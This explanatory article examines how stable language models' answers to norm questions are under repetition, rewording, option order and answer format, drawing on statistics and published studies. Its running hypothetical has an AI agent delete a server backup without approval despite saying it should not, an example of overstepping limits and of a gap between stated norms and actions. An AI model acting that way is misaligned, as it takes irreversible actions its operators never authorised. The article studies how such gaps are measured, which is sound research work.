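# How stable are language models' stated norm answers across wording, answer format and question order?

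## What is a stated norm answer, and why does its stability matter?

A stated norm answer is the reply a language model gives when asked whether an action is permitted, required or wrong. Researchers often compare these answers with the model's conduct in an agentic episode to learn whether a model that calls an action wrong also refrains from it. An agentic episode is a run in which the model pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a file system or a web browser. The comparison only works if the answer is stable. If a model calls an action wrong in one phrasing and acceptable in another, a mismatch between answer and action may reflect little more than the researcher's choice of phrasing.

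In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a model, "May an agent delete a backup without approval?", and the model answers no. Later, in a separate run, she gives the same model a server with a nearly full disk and asks it to free up space. The model deletes an old backup without asking anyone. She compares the two results and reports a gap between the model's answer and its behavior.

That gap is the difference between two measurements, and each could have come out differently. The log file records that the model deleted the backup, but in a second episode it might not have. The "no" is also only one draw from the many answers the model could have given. Suppose the model always deletes the backup, but answers "no" to this question seven times in ten and "yes" three times in ten. If ten researchers each asked once, on average seven would report a gap and three would report consistency, all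 about the same model. The measured difference between stated norm answers and actions, before anyone has corrected it for measurement error, is therefore better called the apparent gap.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's actions with its own stated judgements and checks whether those judgements are stable. Each of its 248 main scenarios includes some pressure that makes breaking a norm advantageous, and the model sees each scenario in two separate calls. In one, the model is the agent ("You are Dana...") and picks an action from a lettered menu. In the other, it reads the same facts about Dana in the third person and picks the option she should choose. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that "a self-referenced gap is only as good as its reference," so the design collects nine judgements on the original wording, adds three paraphrases, and excludes scenarios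 where the judgement is unstable. It also collects 32 actions per scenario. An earlier study by Strakhov and Claude (2025), as Reblitz-Richardson describes it, took one draw for the judgement and one for the action. The actions in the 2026 design are still menu choices, which are quite different from actions such as deleting files on a server.

### How a model arrives at "no"

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. Common words are usually single tokens and rarer words fall into pieces: van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give an example in which "beautiful" stays whole and "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den". For any text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer, made up of the tokens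 $t_1$ to $t_n$, is the product of these steps:

$$\Pr(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\mid\text{prompt},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a token picked by chance early on can affect the rest of the reply. If the reply opens with "No", the rest will mostly give reasons for that answer.

Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much the randomness matters. The model's raw output is a score $z_i$ for each candidate token, and temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

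$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the reply to the backup question can start only with "No" or "Yes", with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of $T=1$. With the same model and question, the probability of "No" rises to 0.77 at $T=0.7$ and to almost 0.99 at $T=0.2$. A study that doesn't report its temperature therefore leaves out part of its measurement. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives 0.7 as the default in most applications, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its default at 1.0.

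At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. The backup question now gets "no" on every repeat because greedy decoding removes the randomness of the draw, but the probabilities behind the draw still depend on the prompt. Suppose the researcher rewords her question as "Is it fine to clear out an old backup if nobody has signed off on it?" and the probability of a reply that forbids the deletion falls from 0.70 to 0.45. At temperature zero she is now told on every repeat that the deletion is fine, the opposite of the answer to her first wording. Sampling at temperature 1 would have shown her that neither answer was close to certain. Because greedy decoding records only the most probable answer, even a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 can reverse the result.

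Even the repeatability is only approximate on commercial services. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0.0 are not fully deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, can change the order of the additions. The numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In models that reason at length before answering, small early rounding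 differences can lead to a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The prompt usually contains more than the question. Chat models receive a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, and user messages, which hold what the user asks. A chat template joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, and the next-token probabilities depend on the whole sequence. In an agentic episode the sequence grows long. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, manages the system message and calls the tools. So when the model deletes the backup, its prompt may include a system message about server maintenance, a list of tools and the output of several earlier commands. When it answered "no", the prompt may have been only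 one sentence, or it may also have included a system message that the researcher didn't write. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the chat template of one open model, OLMo-3, inserts a default system message when the user supplies none.

### Where the variation comes from

In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) review how researchers question language models about these topics. They divide the process into four stages (input, model, output and evaluation) and warn that decisions at each stage can greatly affect the result. For a norm question, these decisions amount to five sources of variation.

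| Source | What changes | In the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Only the random draw, and sometimes the rounding | The researcher sends the identical question twenty times |
| Wording | The words, while the meaning is supposed to stay the same | "Delete" becomes "remove", or "may an agent" becomes "would it be wrong for an agent to" |
| Options and format | The answers on offer, their order, and the form of the reply | Yes or no; yes, no or "it depends"; a rating from 1 to 7; free text |
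| Scoring | The rule that turns a reply into data | "Not normally, but an expired copy is fine" counts as a no under one rule and as a yes under another |
| Surrounding context | Everything else in the token sequence | A system message, earlier questions, or the record of an episode that has just ended |

The wording, the format and the scoring rule together make up an instrument, a complete way of measuring a norm. Two studies can use the same question but different instruments. One might force the model to choose between yes and no and score its written answer, while the other compares the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens.

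Repetition differs from the other four because the prompt stays the same. The share of answers that flip when a researcher asks the same question again is the noise floor, and she can attribute only the flips beyond that share to a new wording.

The effect of wording is harder to judge, because a reworded question may not mean the same thing as the original. Company policy can forbid a deletion that nobody would call wrong, so a model can say that the deletion isn't allowed and also that it wouldn't be wrong, without contradicting itself. Some of the instability in the data will come from models correctly answering slightly different questions.

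### Random and systematic error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges of other models' output, takes from measurement theory a division of error into two kinds. Random error scatters results when someone repeats the same procedure. Systematic error, or bias, shifts them in one direction. For a single recorded answer this gives

$$\text{answer}=\text{norm}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

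where "norm" stands for whatever stable standard the model has, supposing it has one.

More draws reduce the noise. If the model answers "no" with probability $p$, the standard error of the observed share of "no" after $n$ independent draws is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p=0.7$, that is about 0.46 for a single answer and 0.09 for twenty-five. More draws don't reduce the bias. If the phrase "without approval" makes the model more likely to answer "no" whatever the action, a thousand repeats will give a precise estimate that still includes the effect of that phrase.

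Which errors count as systematic depends partly on what the researcher holds fixed. If she uses one wording throughout a study, its effect biases the results in one direction. If she samples twenty of the many wordings she might have used, much of that bias becomes variation that she can see and average over. Pollsters do something similar with answer options. The Pew Research Center says in *Writing Survey Questions* that it shuffles the options for different respondents, and that this spreads order effects randomly but doesn't remove them.

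Noise and bias affect a gap study differently. Noise produces mismatches in both directions, so some models seem to break norms they state and others seem to respect norms they deny. Bias produces mismatches mostly in one direction, which are easy to mistake for hypocrisy. An instrument that elicits "no" too readily will find gaps wherever the model acts on a more permissive standard, while one that elicits "yes" too readily will hide real gaps.

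Bias can also come from a difference between the two halves of the study. In Reblitz-Richardson's design, the model reasons in writing before giving its judgement but must give its action immediately, as a single letter. Collecting more samples cannot average out any resulting bias. Each main scenario is therefore paired with a version without the pressure, and the measure of interest is how much larger the gap between judgement and action is with the pressure than without it.

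### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement with an equivalent instrument. For a model, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) says that estimates must be similar across repeated runs, paraphrases, random seeds, tool configurations and time. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, the paper says that a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shouldn't merely measure politeness, nor a test of calibration merely wordiness.

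An instrument can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a model answers "no" to any question containing "without approval", even when asked whether an agent may tidy its own scratch folder without approval. It would give the same answer about the backup every time, in every format, but that answer would not reflect a norm about backups. This is why *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) calls high reliability a necessary but not a sufficient condition for high validity.

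*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states the old rule that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. It gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which can correlate at most $\sqrt{0.40}\approx 0.63$ with anything else, even something measured without error. (The rule holds for the squared correlation, the share of variance explained, but not for the correlation itself.) If norm questions had that reliability, a model's stated norms would correlate at most 0.63 with its actions, even if it followed its norms perfectly. A modest correlation between stated norms and actions is therefore weak evidence of a gap until someone has measured the reliability.

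It is less clear what unstable answers imply about the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) interprets instability across equivalent prompts as a sign that the measure captures statistical artefacts rather than a real psychological phenomenon. That seems too quick, because the model may have no settled norm about backups, in which case instability is the correct finding.

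### Wording and order effects in people

Wording effects were documented in people long before language models. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which a random half of an American sample was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would "not allow" such speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. Norm questions about an agent are similar, because a researcher might ask either what it may do or what it must not do. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the effect reappeared in 36 later replications across ten countries.

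Question order also affects answers. Silber and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the country, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Answer format has an effect too. When Pew Research Center asked voters in 2008 which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it in their own words. According to the textbook chapter *Constructing Surveys*, such influences add noise at best and systematic bias at worst, which applies equally to models.

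The concern carried over to language models when researchers began giving them surveys written for the public, a practice Ma and colleagues describe. One widely used dataset, OpinionQA, comes from Pew's American Trends Panel. Ma and colleagues also suggest borrowing survey researchers' account of how a person answers (comprehension, retrieval, judgement, reporting), but warn that models are not people. Rugg had to split his sample because a person who has just answered the "allow" question can't come fresh to the "forbid" question. A model can, in a new call that carries nothing over from the last, and a researcher can repeat both versions as often as the budget allows. But 75% "no" from a model is a share of draws from one system, whereas Rugg's 75% is a share of people.

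The size of wording effects has to be measured separately in language models, because these effects are inconsistent even among people. Frankovic reports that a 1989 American survey found no real difference between "forbid" (34%) and "not allow" (35%) for a speech by an admitted communist. Silber and colleagues tested another classic effect, in which adding "the freedom" to a question about a speech against religion raises approval. Among 23,370 respondents in 11 countries, the effect appeared in the United States and four others but not in the remaining six.

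## How often does the answer change when the question is repeated or reworded?

The simplest measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes between two ways of asking the same question. Suppose a researcher asks a model 50 norm questions, then asks them again in different words. If 6 answers change, the flip rate is 12%. Some of those 6 might have changed even without the rewording, so she also repeats the original 50 questions word for word, and 4 answers change. This 8% is the noise floor. The remaining 4 percentage points could be due to the new wording, but they represent only two answers, and with so few questions that difference could easily be luck.

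The noise floor depends on how disagreement is counted. If a model answers "no" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, two draws disagree 42% of the time ($2\times0.7\times0.3$), while three draws are not unanimous 63% of the time. A flip rate and a noise floor can therefore be compared only if both are counted the same way.

Normalised entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over the available options:

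$$NE=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible answers and $p_k$ is the share of repeats that gave answer $k$. The normalised entropy is 0 if every repeat gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. If the backup question gets 12 noes and 3 yeses in fifteen repeats, it is 0.72. If the form had offered five options and the model had still given 12 noes and 3 yeses, it would be 0.31. Normalised entropies from studies with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare.

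Cohen's kappa corrects an agreement rate for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with $p_e$, the agreement expected between two unrelated sets of answers with the same overall proportions. This comparison matters for norm questions because they often describe misconduct, so most answers are "no". Suppose a model answers "no" to 90 of 100 questions in each of two wordings, and 86 of its answers match. Unrelated answers would match on 82% of the questions ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), so kappa is only 0.22. With an even split between yes and no, the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa can also be near zero when raters nearly always agree. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 edited texts. Their overall ratings matched in 94%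 of cases, but kappa was −0.02 because nearly every rating was a pass.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced entropy to this field in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, the study behind the MoralChoice dataset. They treated models as survey respondents and measured uncertainty both within one fixed question form and after averaging over several forms. If a model always answers "no" to one wording of the backup question and always "yes" to another, its entropy is 0 within each wording but 1 after averaging. A researcher who only repeated the first wording would call the model perfectly stable. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) applied an entropy measure to paraphrases of 10,000 moral questions and reported that the mainstream models of the time, now several generations old, were inconsistent.

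### Repeating the identical question

Newer models usually change few of their answers when a moral question is repeated word for word, though some are much less consistent than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested three models with identical prompts after three days to four weeks. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, gave the same answer as before 97.5% and 98.8% of the time. Luna, run at temperature 1, did so only 85.6% of the time.

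About one in seven of Luna's answers changed, but the changes cancelled out, so its average stance across the items moved by just 0.001 (interval −0.024 to +0.026). These changes therefore matter little to a study that reports only the average share of "no" answers, but they are a problem for one that matches each answer to an action on the same item.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) found similarly little change between repeated runs in a task where the model chooses which of two groups of people to save. They ran every baseline twice at temperature 1, with eight trials per comparison. The rate at which models chose one group over the other changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. The most frequent choice changed in 1.8% of comparisons, ranging from none for Llama 3.3 70B to 4.3% for DeepSeek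 V3.2. These figures are low partly because the majority of eight answers varies less than a single answer.

Commercial models can also change without notice, which would make answers collected in different weeks hard to compare. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that results for identical moral prompts agreed within 1.06 percentage points across waves of data collection. In a repeat of the same prompts a month later, 2 of 41 comparisons showed a detectable difference, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

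### Editing the dilemma

The fullest evidence on rewording comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven edited versions of each post. Four other models judged the originals and the edits at temperature 0.4, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to say. The reference verdict for each post was the most frequent of three verdicts on the original, while each edited version got one verdict.

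The edits were of three kinds. Surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Viewpoint edits retold the story in the first person without the forum's jargon, or in the third person about "the main person". Persuasive edits added a cue, such as a statement that the narrator's friends all took the narrator's side. It may be reasonable for a model to change its verdict after a persuasive edit, because the cue is new information.

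| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint edits | Flips after persuasive edits | Three identical runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits fall largely within the noise floor of about 4–13%. That comparison is too generous to the models, because the last column counts how often three runs on the same post fail to agree, while the other counts how often a single run on an edited post differs from the reference verdict. If there were only two verdicts and the less likely one had probability $q$, three runs would fail to agree with probability $3u$, where $u=q(1-q)$. A fourth run would differ from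 the majority of the first three with probability $u(1+4u)$. Since $u$ is at most 0.25, the second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first.

On that basis, repetition alone would flip roughly 3–6% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for surface edits, so the edits flip perhaps 2 to 5 percentage points more. With five verdicts, this arithmetic is only approximate. For GPT-4.1, the difference is visible without any correction, since surface edits flip 7.3% of its verdicts and repetition flips 3.9%. Trivial edits therefore seem to have a small effect.

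Changing the viewpoint flipped far more verdicts than any version of the floor. Third-person narration flipped 27.3% and first-person retelling 21.3%, and 37.9% of the dilemmas survived every surface edit but flipped after a change of viewpoint. It is less clear that viewpoint caused these flips, because the viewpoint versions also changed the question and the verdict labels. The original prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole", while the first-person prompt asked whether the author was "in the wrong". The overall flip rate of 24.3% for viewpoint changes therefore combines the effects of narration, question and labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that retelling a story can change how much agency or social distance it implies, which may matter morally.

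The result is still relevant to gap studies because some of them change the viewpoint between their two halves. In Reblitz-Richardson's design, for instance, the model makes a judgement about Dana in the third person in one half and chooses an action in Dana's place in the other.

Verdicts flipped most often when the original did not single out one party. The flip rate was 54.0% when the original verdict blamed nobody and 50.6% when it blamed everybody, compared with 29.8% when it blamed only the narrator and 8.9% when it blamed only the other party. The order of these rates is more credible than their sizes, because the paper elsewhere gives 30.2% for the nobody-at-fault verdict and the four rates don't fit its overall flip rate of 12.4%. Only the other party was blamed in 55.6% of the reference verdicts, so if the rest had flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would have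 been about 18% or more.

Verdicts that vary when a question is repeated are also more likely to flip when the post is edited, so repetition gives some advance warning of which answers are fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew fifteen verdicts on each of 200 randomly chosen posts and computed the normalised entropy, which averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. One dissenting verdict in fifteen gives 0.15. The correlation between entropy and flipping after an edit ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across models in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Some correlation would appear even if the edits had no effect, because a verdict that varies by itself will often differ between the original and edited versions.

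Repeating a question can show that its answer is fragile, but even a low-entropy answer may change in a new context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that models with initial preferences close to 50/50 flipped more often, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions. Both were decisive about the original scenarios yet frequently reversed their judgements when a variation added an emotional or consequentialist consideration.

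All four models in the Reddit study date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may well behave differently. (A separate experiment in the paper, on the structure of the prompt, produced flip rates similar to those for viewpoint or higher.)

### Newer models

More recent models appear more stable under paraphrase, but the evidence is more limited. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with reasoning mode on and off: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. For each model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 scenarios.

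Ten of the base scenarios came in two equivalent wordings. Every model, with and without reasoning, gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Reasoning didn't improve agreement. Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs without it and on nine with it.

Ten pairs is a small sample, and a model with a true flip rate of 20% would still match on all ten about one time in nine. The verdicts were also coarser than in the Reddit study, where 42% of flips didn't change whether the narrator was blamed, so a yes-or-no scale would have missed them. Madur's results are compatible with real progress since early 2025 but can't establish it.

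Turning on reasoning mode changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The rates for the last three models are close to the 7–8% that surface edits produced in the Reddit study, even though the question stayed the same. Comparisons between the models are unreliable because the amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Still, collecting norm answers in one mode and running agents in the other adds a source of mismatch that is not negligible for some models.

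*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on value conflicts in clinical cases, using paraphrases of five intensities. Paraphrases flipped fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% for identical repeats, and a pooled test found no significant difference. Reversing the values at stake raised the flip rate sharply. This control matters because a setup that always produced the same answer would also look robust to paraphrase.

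The 3% noise floor is probably too low because of how flips were counted. A flip was any answer that differed from the majority answer in the repeat trials, and the 3% came from those same trials. A trial that helps form a majority is less likely to differ from it than a new trial would be. This bias and the lack of a significant difference make it hard to say how much of the gap between 3% and 9% comes from wording.

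Blandfort and colleagues kept the moral question fixed and reworded a sentence placed beside it, "I personally would prefer to save [group]", in ten ways, including capitals, typos, synonyms and the passive voice. They recorded how often four models chose to save the young rather than the old. Without the sentence, GPT-5.2 chose the young 57% of the time. It chose the young more often when the sentence stated a preference for the old, and this held for all ten rewordings.

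The size of the effect was less stable than its direction. Depending on the phrasing, GPT-5.2 chose the young between 63% and 78% of the time when the user preferred the old. Llama 3.3 70B went from 27% with the original sentence to 0.1% with the sentence in the passive voice. Blandfort and colleagues describe the individual values as fluctuating by a few percentage points, which fits many of the values but not these. The norm question itself never changed, so the check does not directly measure the effect of rewording it.

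*Framing* is a looser term than paraphrase and includes changes that can add content. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses the flip rate for paraphrases as a baseline. Across six model families, "value-tinted narration" raised the flip rate 21 percentage points above that baseline, and a "temporal slice" framing raised it 9 points. More vivid narration had no additional effect. However, value-tinted narration may change the question itself as well as its wording.

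### When are two wordings the same question?

A change in answer counts as instability only if the two wordings ask the same thing. One way to check is to list every status the action could have and work out the correct answer to each wording. Two wordings are equivalent if the answer to one always determines the answer to the other.

If "permitted" and "must" refer to the company's rules and "wrong" refers to ethics, the correct answers for the backup are as follows.

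| Status of the deletion | Is it permitted? | Should the agent do it? | Should the agent not do it? | Is it wrong? | Must the agent not do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required or advisable | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Optional | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Allowed but unwise | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Allowed but wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forbidden but harmless | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
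| Forbidden and wrong | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only "Is it permitted?" and "Must the agent not do it?" pass the test. Their answers are opposites in every row, so a model that says "yes" to both has contradicted itself. In every other pair, the answer to one question doesn't always determine the answer to the other. "Is it permitted?" and "Is it wrong?" can have the same answer when policy and ethics differ. Optional actions, which include most of what an agent does on a server, are permitted without being things the agent should do.

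Suppose a model says that the agent is permitted to delete the backup but answers "no" when asked whether it should. A program that counts changed answers would count this as one, but three rows of the table contain this pair, and in each of them both answers are right. Together, the answers rule out the other three rows, so the researcher learns more from the pair than from either answer alone. To call the change an error, she would have to assume that whatever is permitted is also advisable. Wordings that differ in meaning can still expose contradictions. For example, no row has a "yes" to both "should" and "should not". She can count combinations that fit no row, which is a stricter test than counting changed answers.

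The same table also applies to actions. An agent that deletes the backup after the model has said it *should not* may be acting unwisely without breaking a rule, but if the model had said *must not*, the deletion would break a stated rule.

The test is harder to apply in ordinary English than the table suggests. "Must you not delete the backup?" can mean either "Are you forbidden to delete it?" or "Aren't you obliged to delete it?", so a "yes" could mean that deletion is forbidden or that it is required. "You" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the model, the user or people in general. "Do the rules forbid an agent to delete the backup?" avoids both problems.

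### A study of "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a pair of wordings that looks equivalent and isn't quite. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from seven domains, such as medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads a proposal and must agree or disagree, in one of four framings:

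- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

The planned total was 26,880 responses, with 30 samples per combination at temperature 0.7. The endorsement rates below count a response as endorsing the action if it agreed that someone should do it or disagreed that someone should not.

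| Framing | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models | Four small open models (1–4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should act | 25% | 37% | 24% |
| Should not act | 34% | 21% | 77% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means acting | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means acting | 57% | 44% | 100% |

The US group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Chinese group included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. The small models appear to oppose the actions under the first framing and endorse them under the second. Elkins and Chun point out that the last two framings change the goal and add a condition, so differences there don't isolate the effect of negation.

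The reversal looks different in the raw responses, where the small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they rejected about three quarters of both proposals. In the table for the backup, "no" to both is the right response to an optional action. Elkins and Chun recognise that the two sentences are contraries, which can both be false, rather than contradictories, of which exactly one is true. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because human coders who read 198 of the responses found only one that treated the action as permissible but not required.

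That answers most of the objection, though a form that offers only "agree" and "disagree" does little to prompt a model to mention that an action is optional. A general tendency to answer "disagree" would also produce these figures, even in models that process "not" correctly. The written reasons suggest that many of these responses were muddled rather than subtle. The reasoning contradicted the recorded decision in 21 of the 66 coded responses from small models (32%), compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3.0% for the Chinese models. The form asked for the decision first, so the models gave their reasons after they had chosen.

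The human coding also changes the main result. Of the 102 coded responses that the automatic scoring rule counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and 25 of those opposed the action. By the coders' labels, endorsement across the sample fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", whereas by the automatic rule, the average over the 16 models rose from roughly 28% to 42%. A sample of 198 is too small to give exact rates, but much of the apparent reversal seems to come from counting "disagree" as support for the action.

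Answers still change with framing, even in large models. Elkins and Chun measure the gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four framings. The gap was 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.18 for GPT-5.1, and for every model it was larger than sampling noise alone would produce. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. In a subset of seven models, the gaps were larger at temperature zero, probably because greedy decoding turns a small shift in probability into a complete change of answer. The gap also varied by domain (0.65 for finance, 0.36 for medicine), but each domain had only two dilemmas, so this may reflect the particular dilemmas used.

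A researcher can reverse a question by flipping the verb or by recasting the whole sentence, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that this choice also changed the size of the measured effects. For two Claude configurations, the effects of surface wording were smaller when only the verb changed. For Luna, one of the main effects appeared with one kind of reversal and not with the other, so a single negated version has its own bias.

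The robbery dilemma is an extreme case. By the automatic scoring rule, the US models endorsed the robbery 40% of the time when the question was worded "should rob" and 98% of the time when it was worded "should not rob". If the same models then declined to steal as agents, a researcher who had used the second wording would report a gap between their answers and their behavior almost every time.

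## Do answer options, their order and free text give the same answer?

Most studies of stated norms give the model a list of answers to choose from, because a letter is easier to score than free text. But the model may favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, and it may give a different answer, or none, when there is no list.

### Letters and positions

A model can favour an option because of its label, its position, or both. With a label preference, it favours a token such as "A", perhaps because that token is common in ordinary text. With a position preference, it favours a place in the list, such as the last option, which it has read most recently. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested for both by moving the correct answer from A through to D, and found that some models avoided D. Because D is also the last option, this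 test can't show whether the models avoided the letter or the position.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested the effects of label and order separately. They used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, in which the model must choose between two scenarios, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that spare different people. In one variant they swapped the labels and left the scenarios in place, and in another they swapped the scenarios and left the labels in order. The table lists the results that three idealised models would produce, followed by the share of choices that actually changed.

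| Model | Labels swapped | Scenarios swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: follows only the content | 0% | 0% |
| Ideal: follows only the position | 0% | 100% |
| Ideal: follows only the label | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7% | 19.3% |

Mistral 7B chose almost entirely by position. Llama 3.1 70B fits none of the ideal patterns, because swapping the labels changed its choice more often than swapping the scenarios did. Some of those changes may have occurred because a list that starts with "Case 2" looks odd. Oh and Demberg sampled at temperature 0.6, so every figure for a real model also includes some random variation.

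Writing "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and 53% of Llama 2 7B's.

### A model with no view

Suppose a model has no view about deleting backups but picks option A 60% of the time, whatever option A is. A researcher asks it whether deleting a backup is acceptable and offers "A. No" and "B. Yes". The model answers "no" 60% of the time, which looks like a mild norm against deletion. If she asks 25 times and records the majority answer, she will record "no" with a probability of about 85%. At temperature zero, she will get "no" every time. If the model then deletes the backup in half of its agentic episodes, she will report an apparent gap between its stated norm and its behavior in those episodes, even though it has no such norm.

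Counterbalancing, which means presenting every order equally often, exposes the mistake of reading a preference for the letter A as a preference for "no". The model answers "no" in 60% of replies when the options are "A. No" and "B. Yes", but in only 40% when they are "A. Yes" and "B. No". Over both orders "no" averages 50%, while option A still gets 60%, so the preference was for the letter.

A model with a firm view would have been affected much less. Let $v$ be the odds of "no" against "yes" that the model's view alone would produce, and let $b$ be the factor by which the letter A raises the odds of whatever stands beside it. If the two influences multiply, then

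$$\frac{\Pr(\text{no})}{\Pr(\text{yes})}=\begin{cases}v\,b & \text{when option A is "no"}\\[2pt] v/b & \text{when option B is "no"}\end{cases}$$

If a model prefers A 60% of the time, $b=0.6/0.4=1.5$. A model with no view has $v=1$, so it answers "no" 60% of the time when "no" is option A and 40% when it is option B. A model whose view alone would produce 90% "no" has $v=9$, so its odds of answering "no" are 13.5 and 6, or 93% and 86% of the time. Swapping the options therefore changes the share of "no" answers by 20 percentage points for the undecided model and 7 for the decided one.

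The researcher can recover both quantities, because multiplying the two observed odds gives $v^2$ and dividing them gives $b^2$. She needs sampled replies for this, because greedy decoding would give only 0% or 100% in each order.

### Preferences that came from the labels

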